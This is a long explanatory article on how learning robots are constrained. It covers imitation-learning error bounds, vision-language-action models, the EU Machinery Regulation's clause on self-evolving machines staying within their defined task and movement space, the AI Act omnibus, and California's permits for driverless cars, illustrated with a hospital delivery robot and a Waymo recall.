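# Legal and software constraints on what learning robots are permitted to do

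## How a robot learns a job, and what it means to give it a role

Legal and software constraints on learning robots are the rules and mechanisms that limit what a robot may do when its behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. The legal constraints include product safety regulations, operating permits and bans on particular functions. Engineers add others, such as software that checks each movement before the motors carry it out, safety rules written in ordinary language, and systems that check who has asked the robot for what. All of these are meant to keep the robot to its assigned job, but because it learned through training, it contains no description of that job that anyone could read.

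Suppose a hospital has bought a one-armed wheeled robot to carry linen and meals to the doors of its wards. The robot may use the second-floor corridors, but it may not enter patient rooms, touch patients or handle medicines. Its maker trained it by imitation, meaning that operators steered it through deliveries and a neural network learned to reproduce their actions.

### Programs and policies

An older kind of delivery robot runs a program that contains a list of destinations, a map of permitted routes, and a routine for each thing the robot can do: drive to a stop, wait, release the tray. Industrial code is tedious to read and has bugs, but an inspector can still check whether the robot could open a medicine cabinet by searching for a routine that opens cabinets. If there is none, the robot will not open one unless it malfunctions.

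A learning robot runs a policy, which Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* defines as something that maps a set of inputs (the robot's state, its sensor data, any instructions) to a set of robot actions. In current systems the mapping is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a large robot model has billions of them. No single weight stores "carry linen" or "stop at the ward door", so nobody can remove a task the way a programmer deletes a routine.

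Researchers can partly interpret the weights. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a few components inside one robot model reliably indicate which object the arm is about to approach. An observer can use them to identify the current target, but not to list everything the arm might ever pick up. Research on how such models process language is even newer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic study of how changes in wording affect a robot model's internal computation.

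### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning begins with recordings. While an operator steers the hospital robot, a computer stores at each time step t an observation o_t (camera images and the arm's position) and the action a_t that the operator chose. Each delivery yields one long sequence of these pairs. The number of recordings per task can be modest. Libero, a widely used set of 130 simulated tasks, includes 50 successful human demonstrations for each.

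The simplest training method, behavioural cloning, throws all the pairs into one pile and treats them as an ordinary prediction problem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write it as a search for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

Here π(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, given the recorded observation. Flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise. If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss.

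The finished policy then runs in a loop. The cameras deliver an observation, the network turns it into a probability distribution over actions, the computer samples one action, and the motors execute it.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It acts, usually in simulation at first, and a reward function written by the designers scores the outcome. Training then makes actions that led to higher scores more likely. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a robot learning by imitation never receives such a score. Imitation is still popular, they explain, because showing a robot how to grasp something is easy, while writing a reward function that produces a good grasp can be hard. The difference matters for setting limits, because in reinforcement learning a designer can at least write a penalty for entering a patient room into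 the reward function.

### Models that follow instructions

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained to generate robot actions directly.

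A good current example is *π0.7*, a model of about five billion parameters from the US start-up Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Most of the parameters are in a network that Google had already trained on images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements, 50 time steps at a time. The training objective is the one above, except that the probability of an action depends on a prompt as well as on the observation. The training data mix human demonstrations with videos of people, failed attempts, and recordings of earlier models that had improved by reinforcement learning, so the two ways of learning are no longer clearly separate.

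π0.7 can follow some instructions it was not trained on. Ai and colleagues had it press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, all without collecting robot data for those tasks. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In every table-clearing demonstration it was trained on, rubbish went into the rubbish bin and dishes into the dish bin. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did far better than its predecessors, which tended to follow the pattern in the demonstrations.

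Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes tasks never seen in training. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* is less enthusiastic. It reports that the model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps, and that the training data included a different robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen. π0.7 is also not typical of VLA models. *APT* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which most of them use an instruction as little more than a label for a known task, and success collapses on new objects, skills or combinations.

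For anyone who has to limit what a robot does, the concession matters more than the dispute over novelty. If the people who assembled the data cannot say which tasks it covers, a hospital that buys the robot certainly cannot. The buyer is also increasingly separate from the trainer. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers adapt its models to their own robots through a beta service.

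### Why small errors compound

Each action a robot takes changes what its cameras see next, so one mistake can lead to another, whereas a program that sorts photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) made this the central problem of imitation learning. Suppose the hospital robot drifts ten centimetres too close to a wall. The operators never drove there, so no recorded view quite matches what the robot sees, and its next action is less reliable. That action may take it even further from anything in the recordings. A gap between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own mistakes produce it.

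In the classic calculation, a task has T steps, the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert met, and each step can add at most one unit of loss. If every error stayed isolated, the expected loss would be εT. In the worst case, a single error takes the robot off the demonstrated path permanently. The chance of such an error during the task is at most about εT, and the resulting loss is at most T, so the expected loss is at most about εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the expected loss is 0.5 if errors stay isolated and 250 in the worst case. Most of the π0.7 robots run at 50 steps per second, so 500 steps take ten seconds.

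Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this bound. They also cite a milder example from sequence prediction, whose formula gives about 92 mistakes for the same ε and T. So 250 is an upper limit rather than a prediction, but even 92 is nearly 200 times as many as 0.5.

Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the half-trained policy drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add those answers to the data and train again. The bound then falls to uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, the bound in the example is 2.5. If a mistake cannot be corrected, for example because the robot has knocked over a drip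 stand, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. Another drawback is that a half-trained robot has to operate in a corridor while an expert labels its errors.

Foster and colleagues later showed that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss given above can do much better than the old analysis implied. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the same network is used at every time step, and that network can represent the expert, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward also has a fixed cap however long the task runs, the shortfall need not grow with T at all. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game gave results consistent with the theory. For experts who vary their behaviour, as human operators do, the shortfall can still grow quadratically unless further conditions hold.

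That good news depends on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A program can do this when it picks a word or a chess move, but a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for any smooth, deterministic policy that learns from expert recordings alone, even in physical systems where disturbances die away on their own. The proof constructs two systems that cannot be distinguished using the recordings, and shows that any policy that imitates the expert well enough in both will destabilise one of them.

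There are ways around this result, and practitioners were already using some of them. One is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot executes several before querying the network again. Another is to collect demonstrations that vary widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both, on the ground that changing the learning procedure alone is not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the physical system is itself unstable, no method can succeed with only recordings of an expert.

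Lazzati and colleagues quantify the gain. In their setting, the worst case for a policy that picks one action at a time grows like 2^T over T steps. For a policy that picks chunks of k actions, the bound is (k+1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps with chunks of five, these come to roughly a million and 1,296. A policy that picks single actions from a slightly out-of-date observation has the same bound, because less error had built up when the observation was made. On 90 simulated Libero tasks, the single-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked one 89.2% and the delayed one 94.0%.

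None of this enables a robot to correct its own errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors and measured whether they grew or shrank. Neither finishing the chunk (a planned sequence of actions) without new observations nor consulting the policy again consistently shrank the errors, which suggests that robots need separate training to recover from them.

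So εT² remains the worst case in a simple model. A real robot may do far better or far worse, depending on its physics, data and network. All of these bounds measure how much worse the policy performs than the demonstrator, not whether the robot stayed within its limits. Park and colleagues ran π0.5, an older relative of π0.7, in simulated scenes with obstacles and no safety software. In one set of tasks with a moving obstacle, it completed 86.5% of runs but hit something it should have avoided in 84.5%. Only 14.5% of runs were both complete and free of collisions.

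### What a role is

A role is the set of tasks, places, objects, people and conditions within which a robot may act. The hospital robot's task is to make deliveries to ward doors. It may use the second-floor corridors but not enter patient rooms, and it may carry linen and meals but not medicines. It may not touch patients. Conditions specify when these permissions hold or lapse, and a hospital would want one that covers fire alarms, for instance. Each part of the role is a separate limit, since a robot could be in the right corridor at the right hour and still be carrying the wrong thing.

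A role differs from a capability, which is whatever the robot is able to do. A robot can even be capable of tasks that its own training recordings don't include. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a two-armed robot performed tasks for which the company had collected data only on a different type of robot, and the transfer also worked in the other direction. If the hospital robot were built on a model of that kind, its arm might be able to open a drawer or lift a pill cup because another robot had done so in a kitchen, but the role the hospital assigned it would be the same.

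Intended use is the maker's statement of what the product is for, and it has a legal meaning in European machinery law. The maker might sell this robot for carrying any hospital goods, including medicines, but the hospital has given it a narrower job.

An instruction is a single request, and it can fall outside the robot's role. If a nurse tells the robot to take some tablets to room 12, the request is outside its role even if it is within the robot's capability and the maker's intended use. Better instruction-following does not help, because a model that will put dishes in the rubbish when asked is, if anything, more likely to take the tablets. A weaker model of the sort *APT* describes might fail to follow the request, but it might equally fail to follow "stay out of room 12". Sometimes the instruction does not come from a person. In Google DeepMind's system, one model breaks a request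 into steps and passes them to the model that moves the arm, so a request to tidy a trolley could become an order to pick up a medicine cup that nobody mentioned.

### What the demonstrations leave out

Suppose the maker recorded 400 deliveries for the hospital robot, all in the second-floor corridors. In these recordings, the robot never entered a patient room, touched a patient or picked up a medicine. The absence of these actions from the data does not imply that they are prohibited.

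Each term in the training sum concerns an action that an operator took in a recorded situation. If no recording includes a pill cup, no term involves one, and training does not penalize a policy that would grasp one.

Patient rooms are a slightly harder case. Probabilities have to add up to one, so when training makes "stop" more likely at a ward door, it makes "drive on" less likely there. The robot will usually stop at doors that look like the recorded ones. But if every door in the recordings happened to be closed, a policy that stops at thresholds and a policy that stops at closed doors would have the same loss on the 400 deliveries, even though only the first would stop at an open door.

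The recordings also don't show whether an action is missing because the hospital forbids it or because the need for it never came up. The operators never drove into a patient room, which is forbidden, but they may also never have reversed to let a bed go past, which the hospital would be glad to see.

The maker could add some of the missing material. It could record operators halting at open doors. It could also mark room entries as mistakes. Annotators for π0.7 mark stretches of data in which the robot made a mistake, such as carrying out the wrong step, so that the prompt can later ask for behaviour without mistakes. But someone would first have to write the rule down and check the recordings against it, and the policy would learn only a tendency to stay out of rooms. The reversed-bins test shows how far an instruction can counteract such a tendency.

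## The European rule that a robot must stay within its defined task and movement space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into use in the EU. One line in an annex comes close to giving a learning robot a role. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

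The Regulation covers "machinery", roughly an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is joined together for a specific application. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the word "robot" has no function in the Regulation, but that robots will regularly meet this definition unless an exclusion applies. The hospital's delivery robot meets the definition. The old directive governs the robot if its maker places it on the market before the January date, so this section assumes that the maker does so later.

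### The limits a maker has to write down

A machine's intended use is the use its instructions describe. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside those instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". If the hospital robot's instructions cover only linen and meals, a nurse who puts a bag of medicines on the tray because the porter is late is misusing it, and any maker could have predicted that. A child riding on the tray is also foreseeable, but a technician rewiring the arm to lift patients out of bed probably is not.

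Both ideas are used in a risk assessment, which the maker must ensure is done before the machine is sold. The maker first determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides which risks need reducing. The maker must reduce those risks first by designing out the hazard, then by adding protective measures, and last by giving warnings. If the robot's arm could hit someone walking past, the maker should first consider a lighter, weaker arm, then a sensor that stops the arm, and only then a warning in the manual to keep clear.

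If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, the maker's assessment must also include hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of that behaviour. The maker must also design the machine to prevent any abnormal use that would create a risk, so a warning about medicines on the tray may not be enough.

Two general principles soften these requirements. Where the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. A requirement also applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. If the hospital's robot rolled into a room and filmed a patient undressing, the intrusion would count under this law only so far as it harmed someone's health. Mahler points out that health is a fairly broad notion here, since the maker must also consider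 the psychological stress of encountering the machine.

Robots that drive themselves face further rules. Their instructions must specify the intended travel area, the working areas and the danger zones. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Mahler applies this to hospitals, where zoning suits transport robots that stay in the pharmacy or laboratory wings, while robots in corridors and waiting rooms need to detect people. The delivery robot shares its corridors with visitors, so it needs to detect people too.

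### What section 1.2.1 requires

The rule on task and movement space is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which deals with control systems. For every machine, the section requires that neither errors in the control logic nor foreseeable operator mistakes lead to a hazardous situation. Further requirements apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times to correct" the machines to maintain their inherent safety. A later section covers the additional duty to record safety data.

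The Regulation does not define "task and movement space". The most natural reading is that it sets two limits, one on what the machine does and one on where it goes. A robot assigned to carry clean linen along certain corridors would break only the first limit if it carried tablets there, and only the second if it took the linen through a ward outside its permitted area. A maker can draw the movement space on a floor plan, and a short program can compare the robot's position with the plan. The task can't be drawn this way, so some part of the system has to recognise what the robot is carrying.

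Unlike a full role, the clause covers only tasks and places unless the maker writes objects, people or conditions into the task description. For example, medicines are excluded if the task is "deliver linen and meals to ward doors", but not if it is "deliver goods to ward doors".

The wording also allows no error rate. The control system must be "designed and constructed" so that it does not cause actions outside the robot's defined task and movement space. A maker would probably struggle to argue that a learned tendency to stay out of patient rooms is enough, unless it relied on the principle about the state of the art. A maker who takes the clause seriously will probably put a separate mechanism around the policy, such as the safety filters discussed later.

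The duty to keep the machine correctable is vaguer. Mahler takes it to require some way of interrupting or correcting unintended actions, and compares it with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. But the Regulation already requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, so the duty would add very little if correcting meant only stopping. Correcting could instead mean changing what the robot does next time. With a learned policy, a maker would have to do that by restricting the robot from outside or replacing the policy.

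Inspectors face the same difficulty. A national authority can demand a machine's source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The short program that compares the robot's position with a floor plan fits this definition, but the several billion weights of a learned model do not.

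### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

The hospital robot's maker trains the policy and freezes its weights before shipping, so the robot does not learn in use. Most learned systems in machines work this way. Whether the clause applies to them depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", another term the Regulation does not define.

Intertek (2025), a firm that tests and certifies products, argues that the rule covers frozen models. It reads the law as applying to any system that can behave in ways it learned in training, whether the learning stopped at the factory or continues on site. Its example is a neural network that monitors factory equipment for anomalies. The network's parameters are fixed, but unlike a conventional safety system, it responds to patterns it has not seen before. Intertek would also include models adapted from larger pre-trained ones and reinforcement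 learning policies frozen after training. The firm sells AI assurance services, so it benefits from this broad reading, which it attributes to "expert interpretations" without naming an expert.

The law firm Gowling WLG describes the rule differently in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), where the machine has to stay within its limits however its behaviour "evolves during operation", even as the system "adapts and learns". This wording seems to describe learning during use. But according to the same article, any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification, with no exception for frozen models. Mahler treats "self-evolving" and "self-learning" as near equivalents, and illustrates them with a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by learning from its past encounters.

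The wording favours the narrow reading, under which only machines that keep learning count as "self-evolving". The term ordinarily describes something that changes itself. The Regulation also mentions a machine's "learning phase" and requires makers to foresee an "intended evolution" over the machine's life, which a machine with a frozen policy would not have.

The purpose of the rule supports the broad reading. The recital that Mahler quotes justifies the stricter treatment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen policy is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that is still learning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, raised separate concerns about software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale and about whether makers can fully assess the risks of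 machine learning before sale. Freezing the weights does not remove the second concern. In practice, the narrow reading would also cover hardly any machines if Intertek is right that only a small minority of AI applications keep learning in use.

The broad reading seems slightly better. It is also safer for makers, because one who wrongly relies on the narrow reading may sell robots that break the law.

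The Commission could settle much of this in its official guide to the Regulation, but it has not done so yet. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, tracks the official guide's progress in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026. The official guide's editorial group first met in January 2025. On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group on machinery approved four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully agreed on its draft on AI-based safety functions and was still finishing the text on autonomous mobile machines.

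The cybersecurity chapter discusses points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, but it covers protection against outside interference and logs of software versions, not the task and movement space. The reference to point (a) could be misread because the section contains more than one. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding. Makers must comply with the rule from 20 January regardless.

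### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone, through "internal production control", and then attaches the CE mark. Annex I of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

For the products in Part B, such as chainsaws and various presses, the maker may still assess its own work, but only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. For the products in Part A, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do such assessments. The notified body may examine the design as a type, check each unit, or assess the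 maker's whole quality system. Its identification number then follows the CE mark, so buyers can see that an outside body was involved.

Part A has only six entries. Four are traditional hazards, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning:

- safety components whose self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to ensure safety functions, sold separately;
- machinery with such systems built in, "in respect only of those systems".

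How the rule applies depends on what counts as a safety function. A safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping when a person steps in front of the robot is a safety function, but picking up a meal tray is not, even if a large neural network does it.

Suppose the hospital robot has a learned policy for driving and handling trays, while a conventional laser scanner, running a fixed rule, cuts power to the wheels when anything comes too close. Because no learned component ensures a safety function, the robot falls outside Part A, and the maker assesses it without a notified body unless something else about it appears in Annex I. If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, the maker must involve a notified body, which assesses only the person detector. The maker still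 assesses the policy that decides where to drive and what to pick up.

This division is reasonable for preventing collisions, where a simple device can override a complicated policy. It is less reasonable for keeping the robot to its role, because no outsider has to examine the component most likely to take the robot outside its task.

Suppose a robot stays out of patient rooms only because its policy has learned to stop at doors, and the risk assessment relies on that behavior to protect patients. The behavior then looks very much like a protective measure, and the policy like a system that ensures a safety function. On the broad reading of "self-evolving", the maker would need a notified body to assess the policy itself. A maker who wants to avoid that has a good reason to enforce the boundary with conventional software.

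### Machines the Regulation leaves out

The clause does not apply to robots outside the Regulation, which excludes weapons, as well as machines "specially designed and constructed" for military or police purposes. The military and police exclusion depends on what the machine was designed for, so an ordinary inspection robot remains covered when a police force buys it. The research exclusion covers only machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so a company that places prototypes in volunteers' homes to collect training data would struggle to rely on it. Road vehicles, aircraft, fairground equipment and machines for moving performers on stage mostly fall under other rules.

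The exclusion that matters most for general-purpose robots covers household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. Electrically operated furniture is not excluded, so an electric recliner counts as machinery under this law, unlike a washing machine.

A humanoid robot sold for folding laundry and loading dishwashers comes under the radio equipment directive if it has Wi-Fi, but it is unclear whether it is a "household appliance", which the Regulation does not define. It does what appliances do, in the home, but an appliance normally has one function, and this robot is marketed as having no fixed list of them. Because the exclusion covers appliances "intended for domestic use", the maker has some control over whether it applies. The maker has a decent argument that the task and movement clause does not apply if the instructions limit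 the robot to private homes, but the exclusion is hard to claim if they also cover use in hotels and care homes.

So the same humanoid could be subject to the clause in a hospital with trained staff but not in a home with a toddler. In the home, it would still have to meet the safety rules of the directive that covers it, but it would have no legally defined task and movement space to stay within.

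### The move out of the AI Act's main regime

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It places its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if the product requires third-party assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I and the system is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The high-risk requirements apply directly to systems in products covered by the laws in Section A of that annex, but for products covered by the laws in Section B, they apply to makers only through changes to those laws.

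*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. In exchange, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, robustness, quality management and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a maker's high-risk system is presumed to comply if the maker follows the AI Act's harmonised standards.

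The official reasons are that the two laws might overlap, that AI can help to make machines more efficient, and that machinery is specific enough to justify its own regime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, which presents the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), also cites sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The ETUC argues that the move was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork. The Omnibus's preamble supports this point by listing three provisions of the AI Act that let makers include AI checks in the procedures they already run.

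The unions' complaint about a two-year limbo is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products that stayed in Section A, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the duties for machinery would not have started before then anyway. But moving machinery out of Section A means that if the Commission does nothing, there will be no such duties for machinery, while those for medical devices will still start on that date.

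Some of the AI Act's protections may also be lost in the transfer. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the delegated acts are to add "health and safety requirements". The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but some requirements, such as those on bias, fit awkwardly into a law about injuries. The ETUC wants a guarantee that nothing will be weakened, and wants unions and workplace safety experts to take part in the drafting. It also objects that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

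The ETUC's main example is a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to. It fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exempt such systems from the high-risk rules. The Omnibus definition still covers the forklift's braking system, because it includes components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, as well as components whose failure endangers people. Under the preamble, however, AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance does not count as having a safety function.

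A learned delivery policy is harder to classify than the brake, because its purpose is automation but its failure could drive a robot into a patient's bed. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, software could count as a safety component because of either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the guidelines would include software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance, whatever its maker calls it, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. By that reasoning, the delivery policy might well be a safety component. But a high-risk product must also require third-party assessment, and a robot with conventional safety functions generally does not. The requirements due in 2028 will therefore probably not apply to the hospital robot, which was not assessed by a notified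 body.

### Who defines the space

The clause refers to a machine's "defined" task and movement space but does not specify who defines it. Mahler considers this omission the clause's main practical difficulty. A maker sells the robot, but the user typically decides which jobs it does and in which rooms, and changes both from week to week. A new arm or a software update can also extend the robot's tasks and movement space. Mahler leaves the question to future standards and regards the clause, though broad, as groundwork for them.

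Those standards could build on duties elsewhere in the Regulation, which requires the maker to fix the machine's limits in the risk assessment and specify its travel and working areas in the instructions. Both duties would allow the maker to define an outer boundary and the user to choose a smaller area inside it. A standard could require the maker to supply a tool for drawing that smaller area, lock it against casual changes, and make the robot obey whichever boundary is tighter.

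For robots that follow spoken instructions, someone has to define the task before the user makes a request. If the user's latest request defined the task, every request would fall within it, and the task limit would forbid nothing. Even "Take these tablets to room 12" would count as part of the robot's task.

Standards can settle this much, but they are addressed to the maker, as are most of the Regulation's duties. Importers and distributors have some of the remaining duties. A hospital that only uses the robot is none of these, so standards cannot require it to draw a sensible map, even if they require the maker to supply a good map editor. The hospital's position changes if it alters the robot so heavily that this counts as a substantial modification, as a later section explains. National workplace safety rules may fill part of the gap, and the Regulation leaves member states free to make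 them.

The Commission's guide may not help with particular kinds of robot either. IBF Solutions reports that in April 2026 the expert group suggested leaving out type-C standards, which cover specific kinds of machine, so that the guide does not go out of date too quickly. A standard for hospital transport robots would be a type-C standard. In the meantime, each maker decides in its own risk assessment what its robot's space is and who may change it.

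### The blocked corridor

Suppose a broken bed blocks the second-floor corridor while the hospital robot is taking linen to Ward C. The permitted detour goes back past the lifts and around the building. Ward B, an open ward with six patients, is next to the blockage. Its doors are open at both ends, and going through it would take twenty seconds. Every ward door was closed in the 400 recorded deliveries, so nobody knows what the policy will do at an open one.

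If the maker's instructions confine the robot to corridors, a shortcut that leaves them is outside its movement space, even though its task has not changed. The maker must design the control system so that the robot waits, takes the long way round or calls for help instead of taking the shortcut.

Suppose instead that the maker sells the robot for use anywhere on a hospital floor, and the hospital excludes the wards on its own map. The clause's wording leaves open whether that map counts as part of the "defined" space. If it doesn't, the robot can drive through Ward B without breaching the clause, and it breaks only the hospital's rule. If it does, the same trip suggests a defect in a product that should never have been on the market.

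The clause does not apply to this robot if "self-evolving" is read narrowly, because the robot's policy is frozen. The general requirements still apply. The robot must detect people, its movement must take account of the risks in the area where it is meant to work, and errors in its logic must not create hazards. A robot with a working scanner might meet all of these requirements while moving slowly past six sleeping patients.

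Calling a remote supervisor gives the robot only limited help. The supervisory function of a self-driving machine may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, so the supervisor could not use that function to send the robot through Ward B with its linen. If the robot is already in the ward, pressing the emergency stop leaves it standing between the beds, possibly in the way of a resuscitation team. The duty to keep the machine correctable would be useful here if it means that somebody must be able to get the robot out as well as halt it.

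Waiting can also be unsafe, because a robot parked behind a broken bed narrows an escape route if the fire alarm goes off. The maker could write an exception into the defined space, such as permission to pull into the nearest doorway during an alarm. The clause does not prevent this, because it does not fix the size or shape of the space. For the same reason, a maker could define the space as the entire hospital and make the clause almost impossible to break. The main check on that is the risk assessment, which would then have to cover drip lines, oxygen cylinders and confused patients at night. For a robot with conventional safety functions, the maker carries out that assessment itself, and no outside body has to read it before the robot goes on sale.

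## Operating permits and banned functions

Under the task and movement clause, a robot's maker defines the space and often checks its own work. Regulators can limit the maker's discretion with permits and bans. A permit allows a machine to operate only under stated conditions, which an authority can change later. A ban forbids a function everywhere, for every maker. For the hospital robot, a permit might allow deliveries of linen and meals along the second-floor corridors between six in the morning and ten at night. A ban might forbid every delivery robot in the country to handle medicines.

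### How a driverless car gets its limits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars. Each permit is based on an operational design domain, which the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. An early permit for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. The DMV approved the cars for roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, and for rain and light fog. By November 2025, the permitted area had grown to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

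An operational design domain specifies the places and conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to operate. It doesn't need to list tasks, as a hospital robot's role does, because a car only drives.

The maker proposes the domain and the DMV approves it. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker to identify the domain, list the conditions its cars can't handle, and describe what a car will do if it meets one, such as pulling over and stopping. The maker must certify that the cars are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" the domain. The maker must also tell local authorities which roads the cars will use, and on which days and times. Whoever completes the plans and reports signs them under penalty of perjury.

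According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary self-driving car must test it for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for 50,000 miles without one, and submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. This is more scrutiny than the hospital robot would get in Europe. To carry passengers, a company needs a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission. The 2026 rules left the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

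A maker that wants a wider domain must apply again and, for ordinary cars, test for another 25,000 miles. It needs approval before its cars use a new area or type of road, run at different hours, or exceed the approved top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

The DMV can also narrow the domain without suspending the whole permit. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, it can remove areas, road types or weather conditions, cut the number of cars or their hours, or require a person on board. It must normally give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely unless it restricts operations before finishing its investigation. The company can then request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the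 restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones more weight against other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

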